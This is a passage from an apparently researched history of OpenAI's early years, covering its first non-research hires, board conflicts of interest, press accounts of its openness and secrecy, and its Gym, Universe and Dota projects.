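| August 2016 | About 25 | Jack Clark | Reporter, Bloomberg | Press, outreach, policy and strategy | Policy director |
| March 2017 | About 50 | Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | Director overseeing safety and governance | Still a director in 2018 |
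| 2018 | 70 to 100 | Miles Brundage | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford | Policy research | Head of policy research |
| Probably 2018 | 70 to 100 | Daniela Amodei | Manager, Stripe | Managing people | Ran technical teams as well |

### Before there was anyone to do these jobs

At first the founders handled the press themselves. Before Brockman answered Wired's fact-checker in March 2016, he emailed two of his drafts to Musk for approval, copying Musk's aide Sam Teller. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later, the office of New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked Teller for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. In an exchange that included nobody at the lab, Musk sent Teller a statement that ended by explaining why "we created OpenAI".

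The first operations and design staff, Kate Miltenberger and Ludwig Pettersson, joined that May. OpenAI described only their previous work, so we can only guess that they did similar work at the lab. Pettersson presumably knew Brockman from Stripe, but there is no record of how either he or Miltenberger came to join.

### Shivon Zilis, adviser and go-between

Zilis was a partner at Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm, where she followed companies working on machine learning. The founders had been asking her for advice for some months when OpenAI made her an official adviser in mid-2016. None of the founders followed the whole industry full time, and Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, valued her "extremely broad view" of how the field was changing.

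Brockman had offered to make her chief operating officer, according to Local News Matters (2026), which covered her testimony in Musk's lawsuit. She thought a lab with no products didn't need one, and volunteered ten hours a week instead. She told the jury that at 13 she had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's book about machines overtaking human intelligence, ten to fifteen times.

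Zilis met Musk through OpenAI and went on to work for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink. By July 2017 the founders were using her as a channel to him. On 13 July, Brockman texted her a summary of a meeting with Musk that had covered the Dota match, GPUs, a possible merger with the chip startup Cerebras and whether OpenAI should stay a nonprofit. In the messages OpenAI published, Brockman mentioned that Musk planned to ask someone for a donation, and she apparently answered that she would "try to work it for ya". She also carried messages during that autumn's negotiations over a for-profit company. As an adviser she had no vote, but probably few employees knew as much about the lab's plans.

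Zilis's two roles conflicted, and the founders knew about at least part of the problem, because they were using her to reach Musk. It is less clear what they knew after he left the board in February 2018. Zilis testified that she asked Musk whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or start pulling away, and that he told her to stay close. She sometimes passed news of the lab to him and Teller after that. She said she had been asking his advice about "tricky" questions of trust.

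Altman invited Zilis onto the board in 2020. She had twins with Musk in 2021, and the two agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a media outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. The board discussed whether she should remain a director and decided she could. She said that as a director she never discussed her OpenAI work with Musk.

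One later vote supports her. In 2023, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT, she approved the $10 billion Microsoft investment that Musk went on to attack, so she was evidently not voting on his instructions then. The vote doesn't settle what duties she had to OpenAI in 2018, when she was advising the lab, working for Musk and telling him what was going on there.

### Jack Clark, from reporter to policy director

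OpenAI hired Clark in August 2016 as strategy and communications director to help with community outreach, policy, communications and strategy. A larger organisation would have split this work between several people.

According to Roush's *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (2016), Clark had written about data systems and cloud computing for The Register before joining Bloomberg in August 2014 to cover companies such as Oracle and Dell. In Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, a machine transcript of a conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, he recalls that in 2014 he drew graphs of results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and tried to get stories about them published. In 2015 he pitched Bloomberg a story about Nvidia because every AI paper had started mentioning GPUs. He says people thought both ideas were mad.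 The transcript has no speaker labels, but Clark is the only founder who had been a journalist.

Clark's most likely contact at the lab was Dario Amodei. Clark had tried to interview him at a conference in 2015, and later wrote about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Amodei co-wrote at Google. OpenAI then introduced the two men in the same post. Neither has said that Amodei got Clark the job, so the link is an inference from the timing.

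Clark asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter and double his salary, expecting a refusal, and resigned the next morning. His editor, Barr (2025), recalled in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that he told Clark he was making a mistake. Barr couldn't see how the lab would support itself except by asking Musk for more money. The objection was fair, since the lab had thin reserves at the end of that year. Clark said in a tweet, reproduced in Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving*, that he was going because "AI is tremendously important". He planned to study machine learning and drive tractors in England before starting at OpenAI.

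### Holden Karnofsky, the funder's director

Karnofsky's board seat came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in March 2017. Open Philanthropy said that he and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work, and that he would visit about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

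Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had put too much weight at its launch on distributing AI widely, when it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had publicly moved closer to that position, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements, though it expected some to appear. It planned informal yearly reviews and, after three years, a fuller review of whether its involvement was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety.

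It is hard to tell how much Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. He had little formal power, because after Musk left he was one of four directors and the other three were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Much of his influence must have depended on persuading them.

The grant page also disclosed a conflict of interest beyond the shared house and the engagement. Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. In the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that it rated OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs that best fitted its criteria "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors".

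Open Philanthropy responded mainly by disclosing the relationships. It also said it had talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations before deciding. It didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the advice on this grant, which would have been more useful to know. That August it stopped publishing such disclosures for most grants and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says it did this because some of them intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The OpenAI disclosure is among the few it left up.

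### Musk leaves the board

When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It added that he would continue to donate and advise.

Musk's conflict of interest had already begun. The previous June, he had hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to work at Tesla while he was a director of the charity. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt showed the jury an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI to work at Neuralink". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as replying, "I believe it's a free world", and reports that he said people should have the right to work where they want.

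That is a good defence of Karpathy, who was free to take any job, but a weak defence of Musk, because a charity's directors are supposed to put its interests first when they act for it, and OpenAI was desperate to keep its best researchers. Still, the email shows only that he allowed the approach. Another of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered recruiting several more OpenAI staff for Tesla. Zilis generally accepted what the documents contained but offered to "put them in context".

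In the same post, OpenAI named Abbeel, Julia Galef and Maran Nelson as advisers. The post did not describe what Galef or Nelson would do.

### The policy team

In that February post, OpenAI also promised to set out its principles and the policy changes it wanted. The Charter followed in April, and Clark testified before Congress the same month.

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) is an example of what the lab's policy work produced before 2019. Clark submitted it on 18 April 2018 to a House subcommittee on information technology that was holding a series of hearings on AI. He concentrated on ethics, the effects of AI on workers, and the importance of measuring and forecasting progress in AI. He had been interested in measurement since his ImageNet graphs, and he was now helping to run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field. According to the biography posted with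 the testimony (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), he was also on a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His title was still strategy and communications director, but the biography described his focus as policy and strategy.

Miles Brundage joined later that year, or possibly a little before the hearing. When he left in 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had been there for more than six years and had started as a research scientist on the policy team. His doctorate, from Arizona State University, was in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, and he mentioned no training in machine-learning research. He had followed OpenAI since the day it launched, when he stayed up all night writing down what he thought it meant.

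By February 2019 the team also included Amanda Askell, and the three had divided the work. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview, Clark said that Askell and Brundage were producing the basic ideas while he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers, and he called himself a translator. He thought technology companies usually sent someone like a lobbyist or former politician to talk to governments while the people who understood the technology stayed at head office, and neither side learned enough. He preferred to tell governments himself where the technology might go over the next four to five years. In his spare time he wrote a newsletter, *Import AI*, and he said political staff in every country he had visited wanted more to read on the subject.

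The interview took place on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and said it would withhold the full version for fear of misuse. Clark compared this to a lawn-mower company opening its publicity by saying that its mower leaks a bit of oil. He hoped that journalists, who thought such problems got too little coverage, would start a better discussion. One speaker in the Anthropic conversation, probably Clark, remembered sitting in an airport in England, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Dario Amodei that it actually worked and might have huge policy implications.

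The policy staff tried the model early, took part in the debate about releasing it and explained the decision in public. They had a good deal of say for a team of this size, but this isn't evidence that they could have overruled the founders, and nobody in the interview claimed that they could.

### Daniela Amodei and the need for managers

Daniela Amodei worked in nonprofits and international development, then spent about five and a half years at Stripe, where Brockman was her boss for a time. She recalled in the Anthropic conversation that when Brockman was starting OpenAI, she told him her brother Dario was the smartest person she knew and introduced them. Dario joined in 2016, and several of her friends from Stripe also joined.

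She did not say when she joined OpenAI. Open Philanthropy mentioned her in March 2017 only as Karnofsky's fiancée and Dario's sister, so she almost certainly joined after that, and 2018 fits the length of her time at Stripe. She had been thinking of going back to public health, and liked that OpenAI was a nonprofit with a lofty mission. She said the people there had good intentions but seemed "a little bit of a mess" and "definitely needed management help".

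According to Coconote's transcript, she was in charge of people, some of the technical teams and part of the policy work at different times. Tom Brown, the engineer who had joined through StarCraft, reported to her. She therefore had more direct control over staff's daily work than Clark or Karnofsky did, though she had no research background. Her description suggests that Sutskever was optimistic when he wrote in July 2017 that the lab had learned how to organise its team, or that its way of organising stopped working as it grew.

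Her arrival also changed the conflict of interest that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, when a director was engaged to an employee's sister. The director's partner was now an employee herself and was responsible for other staff. There is no record of how the board dealt with this.

### How they got in

Most of the described routes into these jobs ran through personal networks. The evidence is strongest for Stripe, because Daniela Amodei explained the connection and the lab's announcements list other former Stripe staff. It is weaker for Y Combinator. Chris Clark (not Jack Clark) worked at both YC Org and OpenAI, where he had the job Zilis turned down, but his titles don't show how he was chosen.

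The role in hiring of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, is harder to assess. Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Christiano were already housemates. Brundage had written for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, and Open Philanthropy had offered to strengthen OpenAI's ties with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the university Brundage came from. But Brundage doesn't mention an introduction, and he may not have needed one, since he had been working toward the lab's goal since about 2012. These people clearly moved in the same circles, but it is only a guess that this got any particular member of staff a job.

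Karnofsky is the only clear case of a funder's representative, and the evidence for him is the strongest because Open Philanthropy published the arrangement when it began. Zilis is a less clear case because she was advising OpenAI before she went to work for Musk and became his representative.

None of the five is known to have answered a job advertisement. But OpenAI invited applications in its public posts, and in 2018 it accepted people it didn't know into its training programmes, so it may well have hired some of its office staff through open applications. Miltenberger could have been one of them without it being recorded, because people who run an office are seldom interviewed about how they got the job.

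## Reporters' accounts: daily work, openness and secrecy

Reporters picked up things that staff seldom wrote down, such as lunch conversations and complaints that nobody would sign. Their accounts depended on who would talk to them. In 2016 their sources were mostly the founders, who were keen to explain themselves. By 2020 the sources included employees who would speak only anonymously, and the accounts were much less flattering.

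### The founders' account in 2016

In launch week the press had little information besides OpenAI's own post. Three days after it appeared, a columnist for Fortune (2015) called it a manifesto and wrote that the founders wanted to "put their thumbs on the scale in favor of humans".

Wired interviewed Brockman for an article about the lab, published in April 2016. In March the magazine's fact-checker asked him whether it would be accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman's draft answer, which survives in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, politely indicated that it would not. He thought giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but later it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". His only unconditional promise was to give away the benefits of the research. If he sent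 this draft unchanged, Wired knew before publication that the lab's openness had limits.

Tad Friend's profile of Altman, titled "Adding a Zero" in print, came out in The New Yorker in October 2016. It was mainly about Altman as head of Y Combinator, but Friend also heard OpenAI's leaders talking among themselves. Dario Amodei complained that outsiders thought the lab meant to build a friendly AI and then publish its source code. Altman answered that it didn't plan to release all of its code, but he asked his colleagues not to correct the impression, saying that corrections usually made things worse. When Amodei asked what the goal was, Brockman said it was to do the best thing there was to do, and admitted that this was a little vague.

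Altman said this in front of a journalist, so it was hardly a secret. Still, he was content to let people keep believing something he knew was wrong. This is the clearest example from these years of the gap later reporters described between OpenAI's image and its practice.

### From the apartment to the Pioneer Building

Staff began work in January 2016 in Brockman's San Francisco apartment. When Brockman resigned for a few days in 2023, Giles (2023), in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, quoted him recalling "starting in my apartment 8 years ago". The journalist Keach Hagey, who interviewed Altman for her 2025 biography of him, *The Optimist*, has described this period. Audioboom's notes to an interview with her mention a "pirate" spirit and funding through YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm.

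OpenAI offered the benefits of an established technology company before it had an office. In November 2015 Brockman was emailing recruits offers that included health, dental and vision insurance, paid parental leave, help with visas, and unlimited holiday with a recommendation to take four weeks. The lab would pay for a trip to a conference if the employee was presenting its work or had been asked to go. Brockman apologised in advance for any "bumpiness", since these were the first offers he had made.

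OpenAI's later office was in the Pioneer Building, a former trunk factory at 3180 18th Street in the Mission District. CoStar News put its space there at more than 37,100 square feet and reported that Musk had leased it on the lab's behalf. Musk left the board in February 2018, and around that time he told the lab's managers that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI stayed in the building for years afterward. When it moved out, Bisnow's *OpenAI Leaves The Headquarters Where Elon Musk Paid Its Rent* cited an unnamed source who blamed the lab's rivalry with Musk's new AI company, xAI. OpenAI denied this and said it had outgrown the space.

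### Who ran the lab

Altman was still president of Y Combinator for most of this time. Big Think reports that he became chief executive of OpenAI within a year of Musk's departure. On 6 March 2019, Altman told Musk that the new for-profit company would have Altman himself as CEO and Brockman as chairman.

Until then Brockman and Sutskever managed the daily work. They described the arrangement in an email to Musk and Altman in September 2017, when talks about a for-profit company were breaking down. They wrote that they understood technical execution but didn't know how decisions about structure would play out over a year or five years, and that Altman always had an answer when they were stuck. They also thought the nonprofit had succeeded partly because he acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, which they did much less well. In the same email they told Altman that they hadn't been able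 to fully trust his judgement during the talks and didn't understand why he cared so much about being CEO.

Musk visited only occasionally. Sutskever began sending him fortnightly updates in June 2017, partly to help the lab make better use of his visits. That August, while negotiating over how much control Musk would have, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to know whether he planned to spend an hour a week on the project, ten hours, or something in between.

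Brockman and Sutskever kept the whole team informed as the for-profit talks went on. Shivon Zilis told Musk that Altman disliked this and thought it distracted people. By 22 September almost everyone at the lab had heard that the plan was off.

Altman did something similar four months later. The founders were considering raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens to the public. On 21 January 2018, Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about it. He planned to put the idea to the whole staff the next day, ask them to keep it confidential, and let them "weigh in early". Within ten days Musk had refused to support the idea, and Brockman replied that the founders had been moving toward the same view. The staff's objections may have helped end the plan. The managers had trusted perhaps 70 people with a plan that would have made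 headlines, so they weren't yet as secretive with employees as with outsiders.

### Choosing projects

In his 2017 updates, Sutskever listed four main efforts: Dota 2, a robot hand, programs that could quickly learn new games, and agents that improved by competing with each other. He also mentioned a few smaller projects, which he promised to report on once they had results. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* later described the early work as a range of experiments, from toolkits for game-playing AI to robotics, which makes the choice of projects sound looser than it was.

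Judging by the updates, OpenAI favoured projects whose methods would keep improving as hardware grew, and projects whose results would impress ordinary people. Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and competition between agents was attractive because it could keep producing harder problems indefinitely. He also promised that within six months the robot hand would do at least one of three tricks that anyone could see were difficult: solve a Rubik's cube single-handed, spin a pen, or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls.

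Impressive results also helped to raise money. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, and that its need for funds would grow in "lockstep" with the size of those results. This gave him a reason to set bold deadlines, some of which he missed. In December 2018, eighteen months after his promise, Altman told Musk that the lab hoped to show the same three tricks early the next year. Sutskever was franker about the project on learning new games, writing that "we're not where we want to be".

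OpenAI put less weight on academic papers. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of submissions to ICLR, a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded it to the founders as evidence that they were failing. Brockman answered, "We don't encourage paper writing." He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems, and thought the whole field had produced two in five years, one by DeepMind and one by OpenAI.

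He was defending the lab against its main donor, so he had good reason to choose a measure on which it tied for first place. But the remark fits the project list. It is also somewhat at odds with the launch post, which had promised that the lab would strongly encourage researchers to publish. The lab still published a good deal, but by early 2018 its chief technology officer was telling Musk that papers weren't the point.

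### Long hours, shared meals and the Charter

Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review wrote the fullest report on the lab's culture. She spent three days at the office in 2019, after OpenAI had created its for-profit company, and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the lab and other experts. Many insisted on anonymity because they did not have permission to talk or feared retaliation.

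Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that staff voted each year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive, and that about half bet it would be within 15 years. She found that people worked long hours and talked incessantly about their jobs, at meals and while socialising, and that they treated AI research as an identity more than others in the field did.

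The lab's central internal text was the Charter of April 2018. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), summarising Hao's findings, reported that Brockman recited it "like scripture" and that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. Pay can't have been tied to the Charter for more than the last eleven months of the early years. Before that, the mission was probably something staff talked about more than something managers enforced.

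The staff seem to have agreed that something enormous was coming, but not on what it would be. Hao recalled in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* that people used to joke that every employee would describe AGI and the lab's goal differently.

The founders' private messages support Hao's account of how seriously people at the lab took AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that the staff might wake up to AGI if they had the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take two to four more years. In April 2018 Altman told Zilis that the Dota program was improving so sharply that people at the lab worried AGI was closer than they had thought. Neither man was writing for reporters, although Sutskever was asking for money.

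Brockman has described daily work at OpenAI much more plainly. He told Stratechery in 2026 that it looks almost the same as at any other company, with someone debugging a low-level problem and someone else upset about being left out of a meeting. He thought the difference was that people at OpenAI feel the weight of the world on them. Hao saw something similar, but Brockman presents it as a burden the team shares, while she was more worried about how it affected them.

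Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes Sutskever twice burning a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligent AI at company retreats, according to a review in The Nation (2025). Those scenes almost certainly come from after 2019, so they are limited evidence of the small lab's beliefs.

### What Hao alleged, and how good her evidence was

Hao mainly found that OpenAI's private behavior did not match its public statements. She wrote that fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for funds had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* quotes her description of the company as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". In The Guardian's podcast *The OpenAI empire*, she said that OpenAI's people had called themselves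 transparent and collaborative but "were actually very secretive".

Some retellings of Hao's account were harsher than the original. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported the accusation that the lab had "swapped its ideals for cash", while The Next Web noted that Hao had not gone so far as to dismiss its humanitarian mission. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* reported that Musk responded by calling for more openness and tweeting that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high". Musk was hardly neutral, having left the board two years earlier.

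Some AI researchers thought the article unfair. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the field's main professional association and a past critic of OpenAI, said it had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. He had a point about proof, since readers can't check anonymous testimony and words like "obsessed" are the reporter's judgement. But Hao had spoken to many people and had been inside the building, and she doesn't seem to have arrived hostile. According to the publisher's introduction in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she thought OpenAI's people were the good guys when she began covering the lab.

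OpenAI's reaction made Hao's charge about image more believable. The company refused to speak to her for three years after the article, and while she was writing her book, its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters. Her book therefore relies heavily on people who talked without the company's approval. Hagey's biography of Altman has the opposite weakness, because he cooperated with her. The two books have little to disagree about on the apartment and the early funding, but Hao's sources are likely to be harsher than Hagey's about motives.

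The emails also show that OpenAI's founders worried about its image from the start. In November 2015 Brockman wanted the launch post to appeal to the researchers he hoped to hire, while Musk wanted it aimed more at the general public, so that people would "root for us to succeed". In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and Altman replied that he had felt the same and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the requirement. Musk accepted the final terms on condition that Microsoft not use the deal in active messaging, because it was worth more than $50 million to him for the lab not to look like Microsoft's marketing arm. He was protecting OpenAI's independence as well as its image, which are hard to separate in a charity that depends on its reputation.

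In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and "be perceived as" a place that provided a public good to researchers and kept others honest and open by example. The word "tool" suggests that he saw the lab's good conduct partly as an advantage over its rivals.

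In private, OpenAI's leaders talked openly about competing. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of the startup Cerebras. Brockman's 2019 podcast interview helps to explain why. He argued that nobody can hope to invent something that no one else ever would, so the only way to make a difference is to set the "initial conditions" under which a technology is born. His example was the internet, whose creators valued openness. A lab that believes this has to be at or near the front when the technology arrives. By this reasoning, OpenAI's competitiveness followed from its mission as its leaders understood it, and money need not have corrupted that mission.

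### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's people have given safety and the need for compute as reasons the lab became less open. Brockman told Tech Brew in 2020 that the "canonical moment" was the decision in February 2019 not to release the full GPT-2 as open-source software. He said the staff had realised that powerful systems have harmful as well as good uses, and that "there's no undo button for open source." On compute, OpenAI's account of its structure says that the most advanced AI would clearly need more and more of it, and therefore much more money than donations could supply.

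The management scholars Legenvre and Autio argue that OpenAI was never meant to be a purely open-source group, and that its main purpose was to stop a few large technology companies from controlling AI.

The need for compute explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it doesn't by itself explain secrecy, since a lab can rent many GPUs and still publish what it learns. The missing step is competition, which Karpathy described in a January 2018 email to Musk. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't match Google's scale but kept doing research in the open, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and immediately use it at scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". There is no record that they adopted the argument as a reason to publish less, and Brockman had written only hours earlier about leading by example.

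### Sutskever's email as a test

The two sides disagree partly about timing. Hao described ideals that gradually wore away, while OpenAI's defenders say the limits were there from the start. The best evidence is Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016, in which he proposed sharing less over time, because he wrote it three weeks after the launch and had no reason to expect outsiders to read it.

The timing of Sutskever's email favours OpenAI. The lab received its first money on 7 January, five days after he sent it, so he can't have been reacting to a shortage of funds, and there were no investors to please. The idea wasn't new either. In June 2015 Altman had proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and in November he planned the bylaw that would let the board block dangerous releases. Musk agreed to the email within five minutes, which badly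 weakens his later complaint that the others had abandoned a promise of openness.

The email also supports Hao's more damaging claim, that the lab's public statements differed from its private views. In it, Sutskever defended sharing everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The launch post had presented openness as part of the lab's commitment to humanity, without suggesting that it was temporary, and researchers were weighing job offers based on that. The email suggests that Hao was, if anything, too generous about the lab's beginnings, because the founders had never held the ideal of openness as the public understood it.

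In the email, Sutskever argued for sharing less purely on grounds of safety and didn't mention competition with Google or the cost of compute. It therefore can't show that safety, rather than commercial advantage, motivated any particular decision years later. It also has no bearing on whether staff feared retaliation in 2019. Altman and Brockman received the email, but no reply from either has been made public. Brockman did make much the same argument to Wired eleven weeks later.

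OpenAI told the public gradually that it might share less of its research. Wired's fact-checker asked about this in March 2016, and Friend's readers could have learned it that October. The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 said explicitly that the lab published most of its research "today" but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while it shared more work on safety, policy and standards. Anyone who read all of these had fair warning, but people who knew only the launch post and the lab's name did not.

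OpenAI's intentions about openness changed before its practice did. For most of the early years the lab published most of its work, as the Charter said, and GPT-2 was the first prominent case of holding back. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and its profit-making company on 11 March. Staff who worked on the release, such as Jack Clark, gave detailed reasons to do with misuse, and there is no good reason to think they were insincere. But outsiders first saw the lab withhold something for safety less than four weeks before they first saw it seek investors, so it is understandable that many of them connected the two.

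Private papers may contain better evidence about motives. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 on a new investigation by The New Yorker, which drew on memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. The magazine used them to argue that the company had systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. Amodei joined in 2016, so his notes could cover much of OpenAI's time as a small lab, though he now runs Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

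## Papers, code and games: what the mix of people produced

OpenAI's papers and software are better evidence than anyone's private notes of how the lab worked, as opposed to what its leaders wanted. Their credits show roughly how many people each project needed and what sort of people they were, but not how much each person did.

### Gym

In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments, which are the tasks that reinforcement-learning programs learn from. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues explained in *OpenAI Gym* (2016) that all the environments worked the same way. The learning program called one function to start a new attempt and another to take an action. The second function returned what the program could now observe, the reward it had earned and whether the attempt was over. A researcher could so try one method on Atari games, Go, a simulated robot and long addition without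 writing new code to connect it to each one.

The OpenAI Gym paper has seven authors. John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba were researchers, most of the others were engineers, and Ludwig Pettersson was a designer. Many of their decisions were about convenience. They fixed how an environment behaves but left the design of the learning program open, and they promised a new version number whenever an environment changed so that old and new scores would not be mixed up.

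"OpenAI Gym" (2016) asked users to report how fast a program learned as well as its final score. It argued that anyone with enough computing could raise the final score, so comparing final scores would measure computers rather than methods. Two years later, OpenAI used enormous amounts of computing to raise a score in what became its best-known result.

Gym succeeded without needing large computers. *Gymnasium* (2024) calls it the de facto standard of the field. But OpenAI lost interest in it. According to the Farama Foundation, which took over the code in early 2021, nobody had maintained Gym since late 2020, and in many cases it would not install. The foundation's updated version is called Gymnasium.

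### Universe

Someone had to connect each Gym environment by hand. OpenAI released Universe on 5 December 2016, hoping to turn any program into an environment without access to its code. The agent would only see a remote desktop's screen and use its keyboard and mouse, the idea Brockman remembered from November 2015. The long-term aim, set out in OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), was a single agent that could apply its experience from many games and websites to unfamiliar ones.

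OpenAI wanted one process to run 20 environments at 60 frames a second. Copying every screen in full would have moved about 3 gigabytes of data a second, so the team wrote software that updated only the parts of each screen that had changed. Because every Flash game stored its score differently, they used a small neural network to read the score off the screen and turn it into a reward. They looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and released 1,000, of which 100 had a working reward.

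OpenAI credited 31 people for Universe, some from outside the lab. At least 20 of them appear on its staff lists, at a time when it employed about 45, so the project took up a large part of the organisation. Only eight people are credited with training agents or with reinforcement-learning baselines. The other credits cover infrastructure, game integrations, demonstrations, the website, publicity and a set of browser tasks. Researchers did some of this work too. Alec Radford, who would soon lead the work on language models, is listed under game integrations and the website.

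Agents did learn on the easier tasks. After an hour of training, one could play Pong at four times normal speed and scored +17 out of 21, while people scored −11. OpenAI also got agents to play several racing games. On some browser tasks, agents failed to learn by trial and error and succeeded only by imitating recordings of people.

The idea was not unusual at the time. MIT Technology Review noted that DeepMind announced a platform of 3-D environments on the same day. Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that environments and computation, rather than fixed datasets, were becoming AI's strategic battleground.

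Universe did not last, and the notice on OpenAI's *universe* code page sends users to Gym Retro, a later package of about 1,000 classic games. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the browser tasks, said in Patel's 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project was "way too early". An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never reaches a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. If a web form needs ten correct actions in a row, and the agent has twenty to choose from each time, random attempts will succeed about once in ten trillion tries. Karpathy thought agents first needed the general understanding that a network gets from learning language, and developers now build computer-using agents this way.

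He was criticising his own project, which makes him more believable, and the failures on browser tasks fit his account. OpenAI probably also had a practical reason to switch to *Gym Retro*. Universe agents had to play in real time, with delays, through a remote desktop, while *Gym Retro* runs games in emulators and reads scores straight from the game's memory. This made training much easier, but OpenAI gave up Universe's main attraction, that it would work with any program.

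OpenAI archived Gym Retro in May 2026, but the original idea of having AI use computers has done better. Brockman told Stratechery that year that computer use had finally "crossed the threshold" for him with the company's Astra model.

### Friction, and the choice of Dota

Universe brought researchers and engineers together on a large scale, and they may have clashed there. Former employees told The Information about tensions between the two groups on OpenAI projects before Dota. By that account, Brockman worried about falling behind DeepMind and about researchers tinkering with things nobody would ever use, and he pushed the Dota project partly to get the two groups to work well together.

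The account comes from unnamed former employees and appeared only after ChatGPT had made Brockman famous, when it would have been easy to tell a story about how he fixed the culture. In November 2017, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, he said the lab wanted a hard game because games test the limits of algorithms and leave no doubt about whether you have succeeded. This technical motive is compatible with the cultural one, and some of what he said in the same interview supports the former employees.

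He described how puzzled engineers were when they first saw researchers' code. Researchers would keep an experiment as four nearly identical files, numbered one to four, which looked like bad practice to anyone used to software that tracks changes. He learned only by trying an experiment himself that researchers need the old version running beside the new one for comparison. He was already urging engineers to be humble. He argued that a programmer who builds software for doctors will nearly always improve on what they have, but researchers can write their own tools and don't need an engineer to tell them what is wrong with their code.

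On Dota, both groups worked to improve the same number, the best bot's TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses. The team put it on the wall and tried to raise it every week. At first they set targets such as beating a certain player by a certain date, but when they missed one, there was nothing useful they could do about it. They switched to listing what they would try by the following week, and could then fairly blame themselves only if they hadn't tried it.

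### Turning Dota into a training environment

Brockman chose the game by going down the list of the most popular titles on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux, the operating system on the lab's servers, and programs had no official way to control it. Dota 2 was the first on the list that met both conditions. The team chose it in November 2016, and two people started work in late December. By luck, its publisher, Valve, had released an interface for writing bots that same month.

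Before anyone could train anything, the engineers had to do the following.

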